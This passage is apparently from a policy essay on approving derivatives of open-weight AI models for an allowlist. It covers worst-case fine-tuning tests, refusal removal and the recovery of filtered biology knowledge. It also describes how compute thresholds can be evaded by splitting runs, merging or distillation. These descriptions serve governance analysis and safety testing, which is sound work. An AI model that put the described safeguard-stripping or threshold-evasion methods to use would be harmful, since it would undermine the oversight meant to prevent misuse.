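where T is the most harm it will tolerate. "Small" now means "within C", and premise 3 is no longer an assumption, because the evaluators have tried to break it. The parent gets no credit for its refusals, since the evaluators begin by removing them. One test also covers any number of derivatives. If it costs $1 million and the parent has 10,000 derivatives, that comes to $100 each, the price of the cheap tests described earlier.

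Nobody can search the whole set. When evaluators find one very harmful model, they show that the maximum harm is at least that high, but the authority needs to know that it is no higher. Tse and colleagues write that such tests give tighter upper bounds than ordinary evaluations. This holds only to the extent that the evaluators train models about as well as the best attacker would.

### The tests on gpt-oss

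OpenAI ran tests of this kind before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a compute budget of at least $1 million, but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, focusing on biology and computer security.

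For biology, OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals, trained it to research questions on the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. Its scores rose substantially. OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a rival open model.

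Training on 264 computer security practice puzzles barely helped. The score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no model in the comparison broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. The extra security training did little to fix these, but it might affect a parent with better general skills quite differently. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the tuned model did not reach High in either field.

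Wallace and colleagues say they may have missed the true maximum because their datasets were small, the tools they gave the model were simple, and they didn't put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also caution against judging each open model only by how much it adds to the last, since small increases can add up to a dangerous level. The result applies to a 2025 model, and they expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

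As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. In a framework published in November, Tse and colleagues call such tests a necessary step. They reserve unrestricted release for models whose risk stays acceptable even in uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions, and they ask developers to test again after any material change. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, co-wrote the framework, so at least one large open developer has endorsed the principle. But the framework is voluntary and sets no compute budget, which an allowlist would need.

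### Making a parent harder to misuse

A developer whose parent model might fail the test can try to make dangerous derivatives harder to produce. Filtering the pretraining data is the most durable method so far, because later training can't bring out knowledge the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents about biology relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. General performance held up, while scores on the weapons-related biology questions fell sharply.

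The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. The filtering withstood all of this training, lasting more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly disabled one of those other safeguards. This matters for case B because a hospital's notes might have the same effect. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

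The attack used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute (6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 305 × 10⁶), or roughly nine hours on one H100. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the price at under $100 for someone who already has suitable text. They treat that amount of training as enough to recover the lost knowledge, a more pessimistic reading than O'Brien and colleagues give. In their own experiments, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, about tenfold between 150 million and 650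 million parameters.

Newer methods improve on this, though mostly in tests on small models that use medical knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further by interrupting pretraining every 50 steps with one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. Reversing this in a model with 1 billion parameters took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone.

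Even with the twentyfold gain, training a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens takes only about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or half a minute on an H100. That token count isn't comparable with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi stop counting when the model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. This is probably much easier than relearning the answers to expert questions. An authority would have to choose one measure of recovery before it could compare parents.

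Filtering can also fail outright. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no visible effect when they compared the model with a similar one trained on the full datasets.

Defences that developers add after pretraining have done worse. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six of them to four open models and continued the same harmful fine-tuning for longer than such evaluations usually do. All 72 defended runs ended with a model more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of the four models, at the fastest training speed, the defended versions finished almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable.

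### Why a guarantee stops at the tested budget

Zloczower and colleagues attribute these failures to the developer having to choose a defence before release, after which the attacker decides how long to train. Nothing in the weights limits the attacker to the budget the developer assumed. In the notation above, every checkpoint in R(P, C) is also in R(P, 2C), so doubling the budget can raise the maximum harm but not lower it, and a pass at C gives no assurance about 2C.

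For an allowlist, this means counting compute from the parent that the evaluators tested. If each approved derivative could pass on its approval with a new compute budget of C, ten generations could use a total of 10C. Merging ten derivatives has a similar effect without a long chain, since it combines the results of ten separate training runs.

FLOP are also an incomplete measure of what a run can achieve. A model may learn more per token from a stronger model's good answers than from ordinary text, and the count excludes the compute that produced the stronger model. Training methods also improve, so an amount of compute that was safe when the authority tested the parent may produce a more dangerous derivative two years later. The authority would have to repeat the test periodically even if the parent never changed.

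### Cases A to E

At $4 an hour for an H100, the price Maiwald and colleagues use, $1 million buys about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose the authority tests the parent of cases A to E with that budget and the parent passes.

Making the 4-bit copy in case A takes practically no compute, but Casper and colleagues list quantisation among the changes that can impair safety. The parent's approval should therefore cover A only if the evaluators also tested quantised versions. They could make the usual versions themselves with little compute.

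The hospital's adapter (case B) cost less than $3 in computing. Under the original argument, approving it would be unsafe because the training may have weakened the parent's refusals. This hardly matters after the worst-case test, because the evaluators have already removed the refusals completely and found the result tolerable. The authority only needs to confirm which model is the parent and how much training the adapter received. It still wouldn't know whether the adapter gives patients sound advice, because the test covers deliberate misuse, not the accidental faults of emergent misalignment. That gap may be acceptable if the list exists only to prevent catastrophes.

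The rule doesn't cover Case C, because the set R(P, C) contains what someone can make by training the parent further, and the second model's weights come from outside that set. The merge needs its own test because, as the toy example shows, it may not pass even if both parents do.

Case D, the copy with its refusals trained away, used the same amount of compute as B, so any compute limit that allows one also allows the other. When the parent is approved, both join the list. By approving the parent, the authority has in effect accepted this model even when it refuses nothing.

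Suppose the evaluators' version of D turns out to be dangerous. The parent then fails, and an authority that lists only parents that pass must leave it off the list, even though the parent as released refuses the dangerous requests. The hospital loses its adapter because of what someone else could do with the same parent. A milder rule would list the parent but not let its derivatives inherit approval. Controlled chips would then run the parent but not D, and B would again have to wait for a test. Parents are more likely to fail in this way as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Inheritance would therefore work best for weak parents, whose derivatives least need checking.

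Case E, the reinforcement-learning run, would cost about $560,000 at the same price, which is within the budget. But to test what such a run could do, the evaluators would have to spend about as much as E's developer in each dangerous field, and train at least as well. E's developer may also want general skill, while the tests on gpt-oss targeted two specific fields. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, a third field it tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the High level there and a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. E is a much larger change, using more than 8,000 times as much compute as the largest recovery run in the protein experiments. Even if the authority lets B inherit its parent's approval, it has good reason to evaluate E separately.

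## Thresholds that decide which changes need review

The authority needs a rule that tells case E from case B before anyone has tested either, so that it can evaluate E separately and let B through. The rule sorts changes into four groups. An exempt checkpoint goes on the list as soon as its developer submits the digest. A notified one also goes on the list at once, but its developer must describe how they made it. A reviewed one waits for a decision, and a forbidden one cannot be listed.

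All four approval routes depend on a rule for which changes need review. Under self-certification, the rule determines which developers must test their models. With certified enclaves, it determines which training must take place inside one, and under inference-only restrictions, which training requires a licence.

### Test scores and intended use

Behaviour is the most direct thing to measure. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, describes a proposal to treat a modified general-purpose model as new if its behaviour has changed enough. Unlike any count of operations, a refusal test would distinguish D, the copy that no longer refuses, from the hospital's adapter. But someone has to run the test on every submission, and the developer learns the result only after paying for the training.

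A rule can also depend on what the model is for. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider, the party legally responsible for it. This approach suits B, whose mistakes could hurt patients, but it works badly for an allowlist because the same weights can be used for any purpose, and whoever made D can declare a harmless one.

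SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, took the kind of change into account. One version listed "removing safeguards" among the modifications it covered, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. That describes D, but an authority would have to test D or rely on its maker to admit the change.

### The draft agreement's limits

Most existing rules and proposals count compute instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the most detailed limits for derivatives. Under their draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. It has three limits:

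- Training below 10²² FLOP is free of oversight.
- Above 10²² FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- The draft bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP and all training above 10²⁴.

Post-training means any training after a model's pretraining. It also includes all training of models that existed before the agreement took effect.

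An earlier web version, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, treated 30 days without a reply as approval, which is close to a notice system. The current draft has no such provision. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same compute limits and still requires the inspectors' approval. An April revision, described in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), added a memory limit to the definition of chip clusters that owners must register.

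Cases A and C don't count as training at all. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters through gradients or other search or learning methods, and neither rounding weights nor averaging them does that. B and D each used

6 × 22 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

which is about 7,600 times below the first limit, so both are exempt. E used 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the post-training limit, and is banned. F used 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Because F is a new model, the ban for it starts at 10²⁴, but it needs the inspectors' approval.

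So the rule covers F but not D, although D's parent had 57 times as much training as F. This makes more sense given that the draft aims to stop AI from becoming much more capable, not to stop people misusing existing models. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to prevent the use of weights that are already public, but feasible to prevent large modifications to them. The parent of cases A to E must itself have been trained before the agreement, because its 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds the limit for new training. An authority that also cares about misuse would need another way to deal with D.

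E's result depends on whether generating answers counts as training, as it appears to under the draft's definition. If three quarters of E's compute went to generating answers and the authority counted only the compute used to update the weights, E's total would be 5 × 10²² FLOP, and it would need approval instead of being banned.

Other proposals give little guidance on derivatives. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include compute limits. The threshold for an outright training ban ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and only the MIRI draft gives a figure for post-training.

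### The European Union's one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models).

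It chose a relative limit so as to treat large and small models equally. If P is the number of parameters, D the tokens in the original training and d the tokens in the modification, then

compute for the modification / compute for the original = 6Pd / 6PD = d / D

Model size cancels out when the modifier's compute is compared with the parent's, so only the number of training tokens matters. The parent of cases A to E was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier could train it on almost 12 trillion more without becoming a provider. That would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $4.4 million at $4 an hour for an H100. E used 4.2 per cent of the parent's compute and B about 0.00003 per cent, both far below the threshold.

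If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the limit depends on whether the parent has systemic risk. For a parent with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is a third of that figure, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other parents, it is a third of 10²³, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose, or 3.3 × 10²². E used six times that much compute, so its developer would become a provider only if the parent's compute were unknown.

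F isn't a modification, and at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP it falls just below the general-purpose threshold. The Commission allows developers' estimates to be off by 30 per cent, so F's true figure could be as high as 1.09 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

Even a modifier who exceeds the one-third threshold doesn't need permission. They become the provider of the new model and have to document the modification and the data used for it, with further duties if the parent had systemic risk. The threshold applies only to outsiders. If the parent's own developer had made E, the Commission would regard it as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle. That works for deciding who is responsible for a model, but an allowlist has to approve or reject each file, and E has a new digest whoever trained it.

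An April 2026 copy of the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third rule. According to the FAQ, the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers.

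### California's running total

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A derivative therefore starts from its parent's total. Including its parent's training, E totals 4.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 5 per cent of the threshold. Like the European rule, SB 53 imposes duties such as transparency on developers but doesn't require approval for each model.

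The table shows how the three rules apply to the test cases, assuming for C that the second model had as much training as the first.

| Case | MIRI draft | EU: share of the original's compute | SB 53: share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, quantised copy | Exempt | About 0 | 4.8% |
| B, hospital's adapter | Exempt | 0.00003% | 4.8% |
| C, merge | Exempt | About 0, or 100% if the second model's training counts | 4.8%, or 9.5% if both parents count |
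| D, refusals removed | Exempt | 0.00003% | 4.8% |
| E, reinforcement learning | Banned | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| F, new small model | Needs approval | Not a modification | 0.08% |

Neither law would affect any of the six as described, unless C's second parent counts in full under the European rule. Both laws target the largest developers, so an authority that copied the laws' thresholds into an allowlist would exempt nearly everything from review.

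### Splitting a run

The MIRI draft applies its limits to each training run, and its articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding runs together. Eleven runs of 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP are each exempt but total 1.09 × 10²³, which is above the threshold for the post-training ban. E's developer could do the same work in 21 exempt runs.

Splitting a run puts the developer at almost no disadvantage. If engineers save the training algorithm's internal state along with each checkpoint, the divided run ends with practically the same weights as an undivided one. On 1,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, each of the 21 runs would take about seven hours and the whole series about six days. Inspectors who saw the whole series take place in one data centre could argue that it was a single run, but the draft doesn't specify when one run ends and the next begins.

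The European rule has a similar weakness if each modifier treats the model they received as the original. Three developers in a row could each add just under a third of the compute used so far, multiplying the total by almost (4/3)³, or about 2.4, without any of them becoming a provider.

The remedy is to add up the compute used across a checkpoint's ancestry. If a checkpoint results from runs that used c₁, c₂, … cₙ FLOP, a per-run count includes only cₙ, whereas a lifetime count, like the one in SB 53, includes every run and the parent's pretraining. Under the draft's limits, a lifetime count would ban the hospital's adapter before the hospital had trained anything, because the parent alone used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. California avoids this only because its threshold is much higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and any derivative of a parent above that threshold would also exceed it, however small the change.

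Counting from the last ancestor the authority reviewed works better. B then has a count of 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and stays exempt. In the series of eleven runs, the second brings the total to 1.98 × 10²² FLOP and triggers a review. But if each review reset every count to zero, a developer could make E in three approved stages of 6.7 × 10²² FLOP each and never reach the ban at 10²³. For the ban, the authority would need a second count that approvals don't reset.

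Any such count requires knowing each checkpoint's ancestry. A digest doesn't identify a checkpoint's parent, so a developer could submit each of the eleven checkpoints as a fresh derivative of the original. Existing compute rules also depend on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

### Merges and distillation

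A merged model descends from two or more models. Suppose someone merges ten derivatives of the same parent, each trained with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A per-run count gives the merge practically zero. Adding the ten lifetime totals gives 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this counts the parent's pretraining ten times. Counting each distinct run once gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, of which 5 × 10²² came after the parent's review. The compute since that review is enough for the merge to need approval, although each derivative was exempt.

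The European Commission includes the compute behind all the combined weights when it estimates a merged model's cumulative compute. This is cautious, since the sum can greatly overstate what the merge gained. A model made of 99 per cent of one parent's weights and 1 per cent of another's would be assigned the full training compute of both. Under an allowlist, this approach would probably lead to some unnecessary reviews.

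Distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher's outputs, is harder to handle because it transfers abilities but not weights. A student trained from scratch has no parent model, even though it benefits from the teacher's training.

Suppose that the parent of cases A to E wrote all 2 trillion tokens used to train F. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing the text would take

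2 × 22 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.8 × 10²² FLOP

slightly more than F's own training. When the Commission estimates cumulative compute to identify models with systemic risk, it includes this work if the text is private, even for samples that the developer threw away. F's total would then be 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If the text is public, the total stays at 8.4 × 10²². Either way, the Commission leaves out the 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into training the teacher.

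The MIRI draft has a wider gap, because generating text isn't a training run. A student model with 1 billion parameters that learned from 1 trillion tokens generated by the teacher would need only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and would be exempt.

Adding the teacher's full training compute to the student's count would cover distillation, but almost any new model would then inherit compute from teachers its developer couldn't name, because public text now includes a great deal of writing by AI models. An authority could instead require developers to disclose the teachers they used deliberately, and then review the students of powerful ones. That relies on developers' honesty, but it would at least bring distillation within the rule.

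### The case for compute thresholds

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, either from the model's size and data or from the hardware. The Commission accepts both methods. The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the fraction of that speed actually achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models made by continued training, uses it for a trial of abliteration, or refusal removal. Eight chips ran for 900 seconds at 30 per cent of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

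Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. With a compute limit, a developer knows in advance whether to apply for approval, and an inspector can check compliance against the chips and electricity used.

It also exempts most users from review. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10²² FLOP would keep 16 H100s busy for about a week, so hobbyists wouldn't exceed it by accident. This assumes the chips run at full speed. At the more realistic rate used for the test cases, it would take 18 days and cost about $28,000 in chip rental. The conversions and small adapters among the thousands of new models that arrive each day would pass without anyone looking at them.

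The formulas give only rough estimates. For the larger Thomson model, using the fractions measured at each stage gave 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2.2 times the result of assuming 30 per cent throughout. Both figures are above the draft's post-training limit, so the choice of method wouldn't affect the outcome for this model, but it could for a run closer to the limit.

### The case against

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a run at the exempt limit of 10²² FLOP would, after t years, achieve what takes 10²² × 3ᵗ FLOP today. It would match a run at today's threshold for an outright ban when 3ᵗ = 100, after about 4.2 years. To keep the exempt level of ability constant, the authority would have to cut the limit to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP after four years, and more and more ordinary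 fine-tuning would then need review.

Training efficiency also improves in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. Their draft lets officials lower the limits quickly, and it restricts research into better training methods so that the limits need lowering less often. An allowlist without such restrictions would have to rely on revising its limits.

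Compute is also a poor guide to harm for derivatives. The abliteration trial in the *Thomson* report used about 4 per cent of the compute for the re-aligned model it was part of, so a compute-based rule would subject the re-alignment to closer review than the removal of refusals. The draft's exempt allowance is about 770 times the compute that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore filtered knowledge of dangerous biology. A relative limit is no better, since it gives the largest allowance to derivatives of the most heavily trained parents.

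Developers can also make a model more capable without crossing a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified to reach frontier ability while staying below a threshold. Three build on existing models, by fine-tuning a smaller one, reusing components or enlarging a model. The fourth gives the model more compute while it answers, which the thresholds don't count.

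Any compute limit low enough to catch D would also catch the hospital. The authority would do better to keep the current limit and add a quick refusal test wherever a parent's approval depends on its refusals. D would fail that test unless its maker had hidden the change behind a trigger, and the hospital would get its answer in hours instead of weeks. Derivatives of a parent that had passed a worst-case test wouldn't need the refusal test.

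## Review before approval

Under this route, no new checkpoint runs on a controlled chip until the authority has examined it and added its digest to the list. The hospital in case B can train, store and publish its adapter, but can't use it until then. But the authority has to run the checkpoint to test it, so it needs chips that accept unlisted models, or a temporary licence that opens the developer's own chips for the tests. It has to guard both against misuse.

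The authority can examine the training plan, the finished weights or both. By reviewing the plan, it can stop a dangerous run before the weights exist. But a plan doesn't show what the model will be able to do, and a dishonest applicant can describe one run and carry out another. The authority can test finished weights, but by then someone could steal them. American nuclear regulators check at both stages. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of model licensing, notes that a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it.

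A regime that reviewed only finished weights couldn't handle case E, the reinforcement-learning run, which needs a new digest listed after every update. With 1,000 updates and a 30-day wait for each decision, the run would take 82 years. Even a 15-minute automatic test of each update would add more than ten days to a run that takes about six days on 1,000 H100s. The authority would have to approve the whole run before its weights exist.

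The other choice is whether people or software should review each model. Specialists need weeks to examine a model properly, while a program can run a fixed set of tests on it and sign its digest within minutes.

### The procedure in the draft agreement

The web version of the draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It requires a review of training plans for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before such a run starts, the developer's government sends an international agency a dossier containing all the training code and an estimate of the total compute. The agency's staff get supervised access to all the training data, with logs of what they open and protections against copying. The agency can ask for any other document, and it can refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access to the data.

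Engineers often make adjustments during a training run, such as lowering the learning rate. The agency therefore approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer's side only has to report the ones it makes. The draft doesn't define "small". During the run, the agency can request checkpoints, including the final one, and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. By a two-thirds vote, the agency's executive council can also create exceptions for fields such as medical technology, including a presumption of approval for runs in this range.

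The agency can ask for the final model, but nobody needs its approval to use the model. An allowlist would have to add an approval step, since chips would run only weights whose digest is listed.

### When the authority doesn't answer

In this version of the draft, approval is automatic if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend the period any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time. Governments can appeal to the agency's director or executive council against excessive delays, but the draft provides no appeal for developers.

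The choice of default matters most when the authority is overloaded. Suppose it examines a share k of submissions before the deadline, and each examination has a probability m of missing a dangerous checkpoint. If silence means approval, the share of dangerous checkpoints that get onto the list is

km + (1 − k)

If the authority reviews a share k of checkpoints, misses a share m of the dangerous ones it reviews, and approves unreviewed checkpoints by default, then with k = 0.8 and m = 0.1, 28 per cent of dangerous checkpoints get through, most of them unreviewed. If it refuses unreviewed checkpoints instead, the share falls to km, or 8 per cent, but it also refuses a fifth of the harmless ones without review. Approval by default also gives attackers a reason to flood the authority with submissions. If they push k down to 0.2, 82 per cent of dangerous checkpoints get through.

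Unlimited extensions would avoid both kinds of error, but they would let the agency delay indefinitely. An overloaded agency could extend every case with a form letter, and the 30-day limit would then protect nobody. A better rule would allow one extension, with written reasons. If the agency still hadn't decided when the extension ended, small changes would be approved and large ones refused. The hospital would then know the latest date it could expect an answer, and case E couldn't get onto the list because a reviewer was busy.

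### The American review of frontier models

The nearest working example is a voluntary review in the United States, which President Trump established on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to measure models' advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order gives the government no power to refuse a release, and it has no rule for derivatives.

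The length of the review window was disputed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the draft Trump was due to sign on 21 May allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. Industry representatives argued that a longer window would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify risks. It also predicts gaps in coverage if major developers stay out or the criteria for covered models are too narrow.

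Under any rule based on test scores, a developer can't find out whether a model is covered until there is a version of it to test. Because these tests are secret, the developer also can't practice on them beforehand.

The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies, which leaves it unclear whether Chinese models are exempt. Outsiders can fine-tune a model freely only if they have its weights, so the exemption excludes from review many of the derivatives that an allowlist would have to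 handle. The American review therefore provides little evidence on how to approve them.

Since then, the government has concentrated on the companies' own controls. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed voluntary safety commitments on 29 September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the companies and the government agreed on 3 December to deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January. The accord is still non-binding.

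### Whether the American review is licensing

The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless thinks the order has mandatory implications, though it is voluntary in form, and points to the secret benchmarks and the government-managed review window. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note that the order has no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

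Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to impose a real licence requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company disabled both models for everyone. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures.

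The review is legally voluntary, but a large developer has good reason to take part because the government running it has already taken two models off the market for 18 days. A hospital with an adapter faces little of that pressure. An allowlist would apply to both the developer and the hospital, and its chips would enforce every approval decision.

### The case for reviewing first

An authority that runs an allowlist can withdraw approval by removing a model's digest, and chips with the updated list will no longer run the model. For many harms, such as bad legal advice, it could reasonably approve a checkpoint at once and correct mistakes later. But removal comes too late if a criminal needs only one evening with a model to get usable instructions for a weapon. The case for reviewing models before approval is strongest for harms like this, which a single use can cause and nobody can undo.

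Mark and Scher argue that governments usually adapt to a technology after a disaster, as the United States did when it created the Federal Aviation Administration after the 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. They argue that waiting for a disaster may be too late for AI systems that exceed human abilities and pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

Prior review also requires the developer, who knows the most about how the model was trained, to show that it is safe. For derivatives, a mistaken refusal is usually tolerable because the applicant can keep using the approved parent model. The hospital, for example, would have to work with a less useful tool for a while.

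### Delay and the advantage of large firms

The first objection is the queue. If each review took 30 days, 75,000 checkpoints would be waiting at the current rate of publication. The delay would also slow development, because a developer who has to try each version before making the next could get only about 12 versions a year through review. A competitor may also release something better before the first version is approved.

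Delay can make users less safe, too. If the hospital finds that its approved adapter misreads doses, the faulty version stays on the list while the correction awaits approval. The authority could remove the faulty version, but doctors would then have no adapter. The authority would need an urgent procedure for corrections, and developers would have an incentive to describe ordinary updates as corrections.

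The cost of a review falls most heavily on small developers. At $4 an hour for an H100, computing costs about $560,000 for case E and $230,000 for case F, the new small model. A $10,000 evaluation would add 2 per cent to the cost of case E and 4 per cent to that of case F. The hospital spent less than $3 on computing, so the same evaluation would cost more than 3,000 times as much as its training run. The authority could pay for the tests, but small applicants would still have to prepare a dossier without a legal department.

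Large firms may also learn the rules earlier. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations asked the White House in September to publish the American framework. The government had previewed it with selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Prior review doesn't require secrecy, and an authority could publish its criteria on the first day. But it would be harder to stop firms that deal with the reviewers every week from learning what the reviewers look for.

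### What American free-speech law would require

In the United States, the route also has to comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government measures that block speech before publication. Courts haven't settled whether model weights count as speech.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights. They rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software that the government wouldn't let its author publish without a licence. The courts treated source code, which programmers read and discuss, as expression, but an appeals court declined to extend this to object code, which only machines read. Weights resemble object code, since people don't communicate ideas by discussing billions of individual numbers. However, *Bernstein* isn't binding precedent. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There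 Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, likewise argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". Rules on them would then face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

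An allowlist may be easier to defend than a ban on release, because developers could still publish any weights they liked. But Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects text that people write with the help of a language model. A user whose chip blocks a model could argue that the rule restricts this speech.

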